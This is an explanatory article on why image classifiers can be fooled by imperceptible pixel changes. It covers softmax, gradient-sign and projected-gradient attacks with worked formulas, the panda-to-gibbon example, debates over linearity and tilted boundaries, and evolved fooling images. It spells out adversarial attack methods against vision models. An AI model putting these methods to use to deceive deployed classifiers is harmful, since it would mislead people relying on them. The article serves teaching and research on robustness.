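# Why image classifiers respond to visual features that people cannot see

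## Pixels, labels and what "imperceptible" means

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a digital picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "panda", "gibbon" or "ship". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of arithmetic. A training procedure sets the constants in that arithmetic using many labelled photographs, so nobody writes rules for ears or fur. The best classifiers come close to human accuracy on ordinary photographs, but they also respond to patterns in the pixels that people do not notice or that look meaningless to them. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too faint to see can alter the label a classifier gives a photograph. They have argued since then about why this happens and to what extent better training can prevent it.

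### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for the brightness of red, green and blue. Most files store each number in eight bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Classifiers take images of a fixed size; CodeSOTA's *The Benchmark that Changed Everything* lists 224 × 224 pixels as a standard choice. An image of that size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which are the classifier's entire input. Programs often divide them by 255 first, so they range from 0 to 1 and one brightness step is 1/255, or about 0.004.

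The basic operation in an image classifier is a weighted sum. Johnson (2022) illustrates it with a toy image of four grey pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three labels (cat, dog and ship). The label "cat" has four weights, 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, so the weighted sum is 0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 = −97.9. Adding a constant to this sum gives the cat score. Dog and ship have their own weights. A deep network stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple step between layers, such as replacing negative results with zero, and its last layer produces one score per label. Convolutional networks, which dominated image classification for most of the 2010s, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

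A feature is any quantity that a classifier can compute from an image and use to choose a label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines it as a function from images to real numbers. Such a function could measure how furry an image looks, or the strength of a faint pattern that has no name, computed as a weighted sum over thousands of scattered pixels.

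Scores can take any value, so a final step called softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1. If zᵢ is the score of label i, its share is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

If the labels panda, gibbon and ship have scores of 4, 2 and 1, their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, which are the classifier's confidence in each label. Because of the exponential, a moderate change in one score can overturn the result. Raising the gibbon score from 2 to 6 increases its share to 87.6%. Softmax also has no outcome for "none of these", so even a picture of nothing gets shares that add up to 100%, though the formula doesn't force one label to take most of the total.

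When a classifier is well calibrated, the predictions it makes with 84% confidence are right about 84% of the time, but not all classifiers are well calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the average confidence of LeNet, a small early network, closely matched its accuracy, while the average confidence of the more accurate ResNet was substantially higher than its accuracy. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues later found, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), that the newest models of the time, notably those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. A classifier that is well calibrated on photographs may still be poorly calibrated on images computed to mislead it.

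### What training rewards

Training starts from random weights and improves them. *Lecture 3* of a university course (Farhadi and Pratt, 2024) divides this into two steps. The first is to define a loss, a number that measures how bad the scores are on the training images, and the second is to find the weights that make it small. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the share that the correct label receives. If a classifier gives panda 84.4% on a panda photograph, the loss is 0.17. Raising the gibbon score to 6 reduces panda's share to about 12% and increases the loss to 2.13.

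To lower the loss, the training program computes a gradient, which is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, then repeats with the next batch of images. For softmax with cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the score of label i is pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. In the example, the slopes are −0.156 for panda, +0.114 for gibbon and +0.042 for ship, so the step pushes the panda score up and the other two down.

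In a one-layer classifier, the slope for the weight that joins pixel value xₖ to label i is the error, (pᵢ − yᵢ), times xₖ. This formula has no term for whether a person could see the pattern or would count it as part of a panda. The formulas for deep networks are longer, but they also have no such term. As Ilyas and colleagues put it, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

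Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features therefore separated the two classes: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and position. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners. People would have used shape, but nothing in the training images indicated that shape was the intended feature.

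A network's design limits which features it can use. The same researchers point out that a convolutional network could not have used position in this way. But photographs contain far more usable features than the images of stars and moons do, and Geirhos and colleagues include among them fine patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye.

The same calculus can be applied to the pixels instead of the weights. With the weights held fixed, the gradient has 150,528 entries, one for each pixel value, and gives the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises or lowers the probability of any chosen label. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes most methods for misleading a classifier this way. For example, an attacker starts with a picture of an airplane, finds the direction that makes "cat" more probable, and changes the pixels slightly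 in that direction.

### The standard image sets

Most of the experiments use one of three public collections.

| Set | Content | Images | Labels | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grey | 60,000 training, 10,000 test | 10 | 28 × 28 = 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour pictures of animals and vehicles | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | 10 | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 |
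| ImageNet | Colour photographs | 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation, 100,000 test | 1,000 | 150,528 at 224 × 224 |

Census Bureau employees and high-school students wrote the MNIST digits, according to LeCun, Cortes and Burges in *The MNIST Database*. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* gives 6,000 pictures for each CIFAR-10 label. The ImageNet sizes come from ImageNet itself and describe the set used in its annual competition. The full database is much larger, with about 32,000 categories by late 2011, but "trained on ImageNet" typically means trained on the 2012 competition set, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. Of that set's 1,000 labels, 118 are breeds of dog. A classifier that has to tell these breeds apart presumably gains more from fine detail of coat and muzzle than one that only has to tell a frog from a truck.

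### Measuring a small change

A perturbation is a set of small changes, one per pixel value, added to an image. Researchers cap its size with a perturbation budget, written ε, and measure that size in two main ways. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single value. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

Suppose the four grey pixels 56, 231, 24 and 2 become 58, 230, 26 and 2. The changes are +2, −1, +2 and 0. The L∞ size is 2, and the L2 size is √(4 + 1 + 4 + 0) = 3. On the scale from 0 to 1, these sizes become 2/255 and 3/255.

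The two measures can rank the same changes differently. Shifting all 150,528 values of a photograph by one brightness step gives an L∞ size of only 1/255 but an L2 size of about 1.52. Changing a single value from 0 to full brightness gives a size of 1 by both measures, which is smaller than the first change in L2 but the largest possible in L∞. Papers usually quote L∞ budgets as fractions with a denominator of 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps.

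An adversarial example is an image with small, calculated changes that make a classifier mislabel it, though people see no change in its content. Adversarial training means training a classifier on images changed to mislead it, with their correct labels kept. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) frames this as minimising the worst loss that any perturbation within a set size limit can cause.

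Keeping an image's content the same is a weaker requirement than making the change invisible. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a quarter of the full brightness range, which visibly alters the digits. They justified it by noting that each MNIST pixel is practically either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

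### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported changes of this kind for deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a photograph that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by L2 norm, that would produce that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They succeeded repeatedly, getting networks to label photographs of quite different things "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 per pixel value on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

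Random noise did much less damage, so the direction of a change mattered more than its size. The same altered image also often misled other classifiers with different designs or training images, which Goodfellow and colleagues later called the most intriguing of the 2013 findings. This means the problem was probably not a flaw peculiar to one network. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first empirical observation of the phenomenon.

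### How imperceptible is "imperceptible"?

Szegedy and colleagues call their perturbations "hardly perceptible" in the abstract and "imperceptible" in the introduction. Later work often treats a small L∞ budget as enough to guarantee that a perturbation is imperceptible, but the budget only limits how much each pixel value can change and doesn't measure whether people can see the difference.

Two recent papers avoid claiming that their changes are imperceptible. Both use SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images, and LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference that equals 0 for identical images. In *RAID* (2025), a collection of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, the average SSIM was 0.85 at a budget of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. *RAID* adds that good values on such measures show low measured distortion, not whether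 people would notice the change. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), the average LPIPS at 8/255 was 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the image again as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. A close look revealed the 8/255 change in a minority of images.

A more direct test is to ask people whether they can see the changes. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports such a test, using images altered to fool systems that handle both pictures and text rather than image classifiers. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and marked each as perturbed or clean. They identified 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 brightness steps and 27.4% at a budget of 8. They also marked more clean images as perturbed at the lower budget, so they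 probably identified some of those altered images by guessing.

The same paper also compared four methods at the same L∞ budget of 16. Participants had to pick the 20 most perturbed-looking images out of 40, ten from each method. They picked 84% of the images from one method and about 30% from each of the two least noticeable ones. Because everyone had to pick exactly half the images, these percentages only rank the methods against one another and are not detection rates. The ranking still shows that changes within the same L∞ budget can differ widely in how easily people spot them.

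A change of about one brightness step can safely be called "imperceptible". With a budget of 8/255, most people will miss most changes. At 16/255, whether they notice depends a good deal on how the attacker spreads the change over the picture.

### Three cases that popular accounts run together

In the best-known example, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after faint computed static is added. People cannot tell the two photographs apart. Results on adversarial examples in photographs concern this kind of imperceptible change, as does work on non-robust features. These features predict the label on ordinary images, but a tiny perturbation can reverse their link to it. Adversarial training is mainly an attempt to deal with such changes.

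Fooling images, unlike faint signals in photographs, are patterns that people can see clearly but in which they find no object. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presented static and coloured patterns that networks labelled as lions and other familiar things with near certainty. A theory of faint signals inside photographs may or may not explain these confident labels.

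People see and understand some other cues but would not rely on them. When an image combines the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, a standard network labels it "elephant", while a person labels it "cat". The person can see and name the elephant skin but gives more weight to shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) made this finding about convolutional neural networks (CNNs) famous, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the test behind it. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes the narrower argument that images with conflicting cues show which cue determines the label, but not how much a classifier needs each cue on an ordinary photograph.

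Studies of spatial frequency, meaning how finely brightness or colour varies across an image, involve both features that people can see and features that they can't. Some of the fine detail in a photograph is too faint for people to notice, but some of it, such as the texture of fur, is visible.

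## How a small change turns a panda into a gibbon

GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues used the network and the photograph to compute a pattern of coloured static, multiplied it by 0.007 and added it to the photograph. GoogLeNet labelled the resulting picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the static alone "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence.

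GoogLeNet was 57.7% confident in the correct label, panda, before the change and 99.3% confident in the wrong label, gibbon, after it. Under softmax, the difference between two labels' scores is the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities. Before the change, gibbon had at most 42.3% of the probability, so the panda score was ahead by at least ln(57.7/42.3), or 0.3. Afterwards, panda had at most 0.7%, so the gibbon score was ahead by at least ln(99.3/0.7), or 5.0. The gap between the two scores therefore shifted by at least 5.3, although no input value changed by more than 0.007.

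### What the static is

According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the factor 0.007 corresponds to one brightness step of an 8-bit image on the scale to which GoogLeNet's software converts pixel values. A scale from −1 to 1, for instance, would have steps of 2/255, or about 0.0078. On a scale from 0 to 1, a step is only about 0.004, so 0.007 would be nearly two steps.

Goodfellow adds in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that he and his colleagues changed the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, and that the change was too small to alter the published 8-bit picture. The two accounts don't quite agree, because a full-step change would alter an 8-bit file, while rounding removes any change smaller than half a step. In either account, no pixel value moved by more than about one step out of 255. If the second account is right, the published "gibbon" is identical to the published panda, and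 feeding it back into GoogLeNet would presumably give "panda" again.

The static looks random but is calculated from the network and the photograph. Each entry is +1 or −1, depending on whether a slightly higher value at that point would raise or lower the network's loss. Random static does much less harm, even when it is stronger. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* lists a comparison that Szegedy and colleagues made on handwritten digits. With random noise of average size 0.1 per pixel, 51% of the digits still got the right label, but none did with computed changes of average size 0.063.

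When GoogLeNet classified the static alone, it weakly preferred "nematode" (an even split over 1,000 labels would give each of them 0.1%), so the static doesn't contain a faint picture of a gibbon either. The method also never specifies a gibbon. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that it only raises the loss for the correct label, without choosing which wrong label replaces it. They add that on ImageNet this can lead to dull mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another.

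### Why many small changes add up

The toy classifier with four grey pixels shows how this works. Its weights for "cat" were 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the weighted sum was −97.9. If an attacker can change each pixel by one brightness step, they can raise the sum most by brightening the three pixels with positive weights and darkening the one with a negative weight. The sum then rises by 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.8, to −95.1.

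The general case works the same way. If w is the list of weights, x the image and η the change, the new score is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η,

where the dot stands for a weighted sum. When no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the largest possible increase comes from η = ε·sign(w), which is +ε wherever the weight is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. The increase is ε times the sum of all the |wᵢ|. With n inputs and weights of average size m, that is εmn. The L∞ size of the change is ε however many inputs there are, but its effect on the score grows with n.

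An ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values. If all the weights have the same size m and ε is 0.007, the aligned change moves the score by 0.007 × 150,528 × m, or about 1,054m. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of a sum of n random signs is √n, so the score typically moves by 0.007 × 388 × m, or about 2.7m. The aligned change is about 388 times as effective, although both change every pixel value by the same amount. To match it, random static would need a strength of about 2.7 per pixel value, which is more than twice the full range from black (0) to white (1). With only four pixel values, the ratio would be 2.

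*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a version of this for linear classifiers, showing that they withstand random noise better than computed changes by a factor that grows as the square root of the number of inputs. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers, with limits that depend on how sharply the boundary between two labels curves. So the gap between random noise and computed changes, which puzzled readers of the 2013 results, follows from the geometry of high-dimensional space as long as the boundary is fairly flat.

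Goodfellow and colleagues describe the effect as a kind of accidental steganography, which means hiding a message in an ordinary-looking picture. A linear classifier responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger. An 8-bit file discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should ignore such differences, but a weighted sum adds them all up.

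### From a weighted sum to a network

A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but close to a given image it behaves roughly like one, with the gradient in the role of the weights. If J(θ, x, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ on image x with correct label y, then for a small change η

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y),

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The argument for the weighted sum now gives the best change within the budget:

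η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method and used it to produce the static added to the panda photograph. The program runs the photograph through the network and computes the loss for "panda". It then works backwards through the layers to find the slope of the loss for each pixel value, keeps only the signs of the slopes, and multiplies them by ε. This takes one backward pass, whereas the search Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 required a lot of computation.

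The approximation only has to hold between the original image and the altered one. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that it does, because networks use nearly linear parts such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative results with zero, and the maxout unit, which passes on the largest of several weighted sums. These parts make networks easy to train but, if they are right, also easy to mislead.

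They tested the method on four classifiers:

| Classifier | Images | Budget (ε) | Error on changed images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | MNIST, only 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

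The logistic regression had an error rate of only 1.6% on unchanged 3s and 7s. The budgets in the table are much larger than the one used for the panda. A change of 0.25 is easy to see on a digit, and the CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is about a fifth of their usual spread. The table is therefore good evidence that a single straight step misleads several kinds of classifier, but weaker evidence that a step too small to see would do the same.

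As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with random noise of the same L∞ size as the attack, to test whether this would make the networks more resistant. A network trained without noise got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong. The error was 86.2% when training added +ε or −ε at random to each pixel, and 90.4% when it added a random amount between −ε and +ε, so the noise made hardly any difference. The linear argument predicts this result, since random noise on average has no effect on a weighted sum and so almost never produces the changes that do damage. Adversarial training, which uses aligned changes, helped much more.

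"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests the idea that each network has its own quirks, which would cancel out in a group. The researchers averaged the outputs of twelve maxout networks trained from different random starts. The group misclassified 91.1% of images altered to fool it as a whole, and 87.9% when the changes were computed from just one of the twelve networks.

A radial basis function (RBF) network is a classifier that gives a high score only to images close to a stored pattern. Its score falls off in every direction from that pattern, so it can't keep gaining confidence along a straight line. On the attacked digits, an RBF network was wrong 55.4% of the time, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. This fits the view that linear behaviour causes the *confident* mistakes. However, RBF networks generalise poorly,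 and the researchers failed to train deeper versions that kept the resistance to attack and also fitted the training images well.

### Repeating the step

The fast method takes one long step in a direction that it computes at the starting image. Kurakin and colleagues split the journey into short steps and computed a new gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the size of each step, and Clip moves any pixel value that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 255, back to the nearest allowed value. If a pixel starts at 100 and ε is 8, it can end anywhere from 92 to 108, and Clip changes 109 to 108. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1, with 10 rounds for ε = 8 and 20 rounds for ε = 16.

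To get a particular wrong label, an attacker replaces y with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Kurakin and colleagues chose the label to which the network gave the lowest probability for the original photograph, which can make the network classify a dog as an airplane.

They compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 network. The single-step method roughly halved the network's accuracy at a budget of 2 brightness steps out of 255. Accuracy changed little as the budget rose to 32, and approached zero only at 128, when people could no longer recognise the pictures either. The repeated version lowered accuracy more than the single step at budgets below 48, and the version aimed at the least likely label made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

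Comparing one long step with many short ones also tests the linear explanation. In an exactly linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so both methods would end at the same point. Repeated steps work better only because the network is not exactly linear.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* treats the repeated method as a case of projected gradient descent, or PGD, a standard technique for optimising within limits. "Projected" refers to the clipping, which moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. The paper also starts the search from random points within the budget, to check whether the result depends on the starting point. For each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, the researchers ran the search from 100,000 starting points. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses. The researchers concluded that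 an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD. The experiments support this conjecture but don't prove it, and rare, isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

### How far linearity explains it

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports that some successful changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. A purely linear account can't explain this, because such a change would lower the loss in a linear classifier. Successful changes also matched the gradient less closely as the allowed size of the change grew.

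Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity. A network built from ReLUs is linear in pieces, meaning that its slopes stay constant within a region and change at the border to the next. They devised an algorithm that finds every border along a straight line between two images, and used it to examine the surroundings of test images. They report that the core assumption of the linear explanation failed on several networks. A linear estimate can still be accurate across borders if the slopes on both sides are similar, so this finding alone doesn't rule out a large linear component. Their result for networks trained with DiffAI, a method of protection against such attacks, is harder to reconcile with the explanation. These networks behaved *more* linearly than ordinary ones, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues expected resistance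 to require less linear models.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent text on the theory of deep learning, still presents the linear argument as the first-order explanation. It compares the combined effect of the small changes with the classifier's margin, which is how far the score has to move before the label changes. 1,054m is large only if it exceeds the margin, and the linear argument does not specify the margin's size.

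Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, based their objection on this gap. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as n grows, the score, w·x, grows in proportion to n, just as the effect of the change, w·η, does. The ratio between the two therefore stays the same, and extra pixels don't help the attacker.

They checked this on MNIST 3s and 7s by enlarging the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. At each size, they trained a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary to leave the widest gap between two classes. Both machines had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them mislabel 99% of the digits took changes with an L2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both work out to about 0.16 per pixel. The test shows that higher resolution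 does not by itself make a classifier easier to fool. But enlarging a digit mostly copies existing information, so the result may not hold for photographs in which extra pixels add new detail.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed two classes of pictures on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each picture has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 pictures of each class learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. The most efficient way to change its answer on a picture from the black class is to brighten the whole right half. Halfway to white, the right half is grey, and people can't assign the picture to a class either. Once the right half is white, the new label is correct. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so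 linearity and high dimension together are not enough to produce adversarial examples.

### Tilted boundaries

According to Tanay and Griffin, the boundary must also lie close to the images because it tilts in a direction in which they hardly vary. Suppose each image is described by two numbers, a and b, where a is +1 for pandas and −1 for gibbons, and b always stays within 0.001 of zero. One classifier uses a as its score, another uses a + 100b, and both call an image a panda if its score is positive. On real images, 100b stays between −0.1 and 0.1, so both classifiers label every image correctly. But an attacker can make the second classifier call every panda a gibbon by lowering b by slightly more than 0.01. To fool the first classifier, the attacker would have to change a by 1. Testing on real images wouldn't reveal this difference, because none of them has a b of −0.01.

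Their formula for the general case shows that the boundary can tilt a long way while few labels change. In their example, the data has a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the second direction changes only 0.2% of the labels.

To find out when training produces such tilts, Tanay and Griffin varied the regularisation, a setting that discourages a classifier from fitting the training images too closely. They measured tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. With strong regularisation the angle was about 4 degrees, and the changes needed to fool the classifier were large, visible smears with the shape of a 3 minus a 7. With weak regularisation the angle was about 83 degrees, and the changes were smaller and looked more like fine static. The error on training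 images also approached zero while the error on new images rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

A linear classifier can therefore misclassify an image because of static like the panda's, but only when it tilts. Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks do something similar and that overfitting is the cause, but they tested only linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues had already objected to overfitting accounts in general, because separately trained networks often make the same mistakes on the same altered images. Goodfellow also reported that several standard forms of regularisation failed to solve the problem. Tilt is not a defect in itself. In Tanay and Griffin's tests, the classifier that did best on new digits had moderate regularisation and some tilt, mainly in directions in which the digits vary a lot. Directions with little variation began to dominate only in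 the classifiers that overfitted. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt in directions with little variation.

### A theorem about untrained networks

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel calculate the margin for convolutional networks with random weights. They prove that, for a fixed input whose values all lie between −1 and 1, a single gradient step reverses the network's answer with probability at least 0.95. The L2 length of the step stays below a constant, regardless of the number of input values, n. The L2 length of the input itself grows as √n unless most of its values are near zero, so the change shrinks relative to the image as images get larger. No method could do much better, because even a random linear classifier requires a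 change of about that relative size.

The proof is a careful version of the linear argument, and it needs three facts, each of which holds with high probability. The network's output on the input is at most some constant a. The gradient there has a length of at least another constant, C. And within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length remains at least 2C/3. Moving that distance against the gradient therefore lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. Since the output was at most a, it falls below zero and the label flips. (The full proof then replaces this continuous path with a single step.)

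The theorem comes with several conditions:

- The weights are random, as they are before training starts.
- The network sorts inputs into two classes.
- The number of layers is fixed, and the layers may not widen too much from one to the next.
- The function applied between layers is smooth. This excludes the ReLU, though not smoothed versions of it.

The constants depend on the design of the network, so the theorem doesn't give the size, in brightness steps, of the change needed to fool GoogLeNet or any other real classifier. An earlier paper, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025), does cover ReLU networks of fixed depth and any width, but the changes it guarantees are larger, and it gives no comparable method for finding them.

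Tanay and Griffin's objection does not apply to random weights. They assumed that the score grows in proportion to n, which happens when the weights line up with something in the image. With random weights, the terms of w·x mostly cancel, so the score grows only as √n. For 150,528 pixel values of about 0.5 and random weights of size m, the score is typically around 194m. An aligned change of 0.0013 per pixel value, a third of one brightness step, is enough to cancel it.

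Overfitting is not necessary for this kind of sensitivity, because untrained networks show it without having fitted any images, although overfitting may make it worse in trained networks. But an untrained network's labels are arbitrary, so changing one is less remarkable than turning a confident "panda" into a confident "gibbon". Training aligns the weights with real photographs, which makes the scores larger and also alters how steeply they change with the input. The size of the change needed to switch a trained network's label depends on which features its weights have come to match.

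## Static and coloured patterns labelled as animals

Nguyen and colleagues searched for pictures that would get high confidence for each label, hoping to recognise what was in them. The search unintentionally produced fooling images, which are confidently labelled patterns in which people find no object.

They ran the search on two convolutional networks. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, had an error rate of 42.6% on ordinary photographs. LeNet, trained on MNIST, had an error rate of 0.94% on ordinary digits.

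### How the search works

The search imitates evolution. For each label, a program stores the image that has received the network's highest confidence for that label so far. In each round, it picks a stored image at random, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. If the new image gets more confidence for any label than the image stored for that label, it replaces that image. A mutated copy of the "starfish" image can therefore become the new "baseball" image. The program uses only the network's confidences, not its gradients, and nobody checks whether the images look like anything.

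The researchers stored the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel value is a separate number. Each number starts out random and has a 10% chance of changing in a mutation, a rate that halves every 1,000 generations. Because the values change independently, the images still look like static as they evolve.

The indirect encoding stores a formula for the picture. A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) takes the position of a pixel, (x, y), and returns its colour, using simple functions such as sines and bell curves. A bell curve of x makes the picture symmetrical from left to right, and a sine of y makes bands that repeat from top to bottom. One mutation can alter the whole picture. The encoding produces regular coloured designs that people liken to tie-dye.

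The CPPN encoding can also produce pictures that people recognise. Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolved CPPN pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and then named what they saw. AlexNet's top label for these pictures was often related to the name the visitor had given.

### What the search found

| Training images | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixel by pixel | 200 | 99.99% |
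| MNIST | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Pixel by pixel | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

On MNIST, both encodings produced images that look nothing like digits but that LeNet labelled as digits with near certainty. ImageNet was much harder for the direct encoding. After 20,000 generations, its static had reached at least 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 labels. The CPPN patterns did far better in 5,000 generations. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% on real photographs that it labelled correctly and 60.3% on all the validation photographs. A typical CPPN pattern got about as much confidence as a correctly labelled photograph.

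Nguyen and colleagues also made images without an evolutionary algorithm, by starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and following the gradient towards a chosen label. Most of the images were unrecognisable, but the classifier gave them the chosen label with 99.99% confidence. When the researchers added penalties that favour smaller or smoother pixel values, the images became more recognisable, and the confidence usually fell slightly.

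Some of the images also fool other networks. The researchers trained two copies of the ImageNet network from different random starts. On average, 64.4% of the patterns evolved on one copy got the same top label from the other, but only 6.1% got it from both with at least 99% confidence. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, about a fifth of the patterns kept their label. This is far above the 0.1% expected by chance, but most patterns are still specific to one design. When the researchers ran the search against an average of three networks, it still found patterns with at least 90% confidence for 231 labels after 4,000 generations.

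### What ordinary static does

The paper's abstract mentions white noise that a network labels as a lion. That noise had been through thousands of rounds of selection, and ImageNet networks respond differently to ordinary random static. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) tested the network Inception-v4 on 100 images of random noise. The top label was "kite", with an average confidence of 8.4%, and the top five labels together got 19.6%. These figures are well above an even split but far from certainty. The network responded more strongly to abstract art, which has more structure. For 7 of 11 Jackson Pollock paintings, it gave a single label, such as "spider web", "poncho" or "ant", more than 50% confidence.

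Classifiers trained on smaller images are easier to mislead. Goodfellow and colleagues drew 10,000 images of static from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted an error whenever a classifier assigned any class a probability above 50%. An MNIST maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 made it on 93.4% of 1,000 such images. They called the evolutionary search "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet.

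About two thirds of the values in Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST static fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the inputs are not valid pictures. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, kept their noise within that range. They blurred random or shuffled pixels and stretched the result to full contrast. On this noise, a LeNet-style network trained on MNIST had an average confidence of 46.3%. A network trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 82.5%, compared with 94.9% on real CIFAR-10 test pictures. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Goodfellow and colleagues, because the networks and the noise both differ, but the two sets do show that high confidence on unselected noise is common on CIFAR-10 and less dependable on MNIST.

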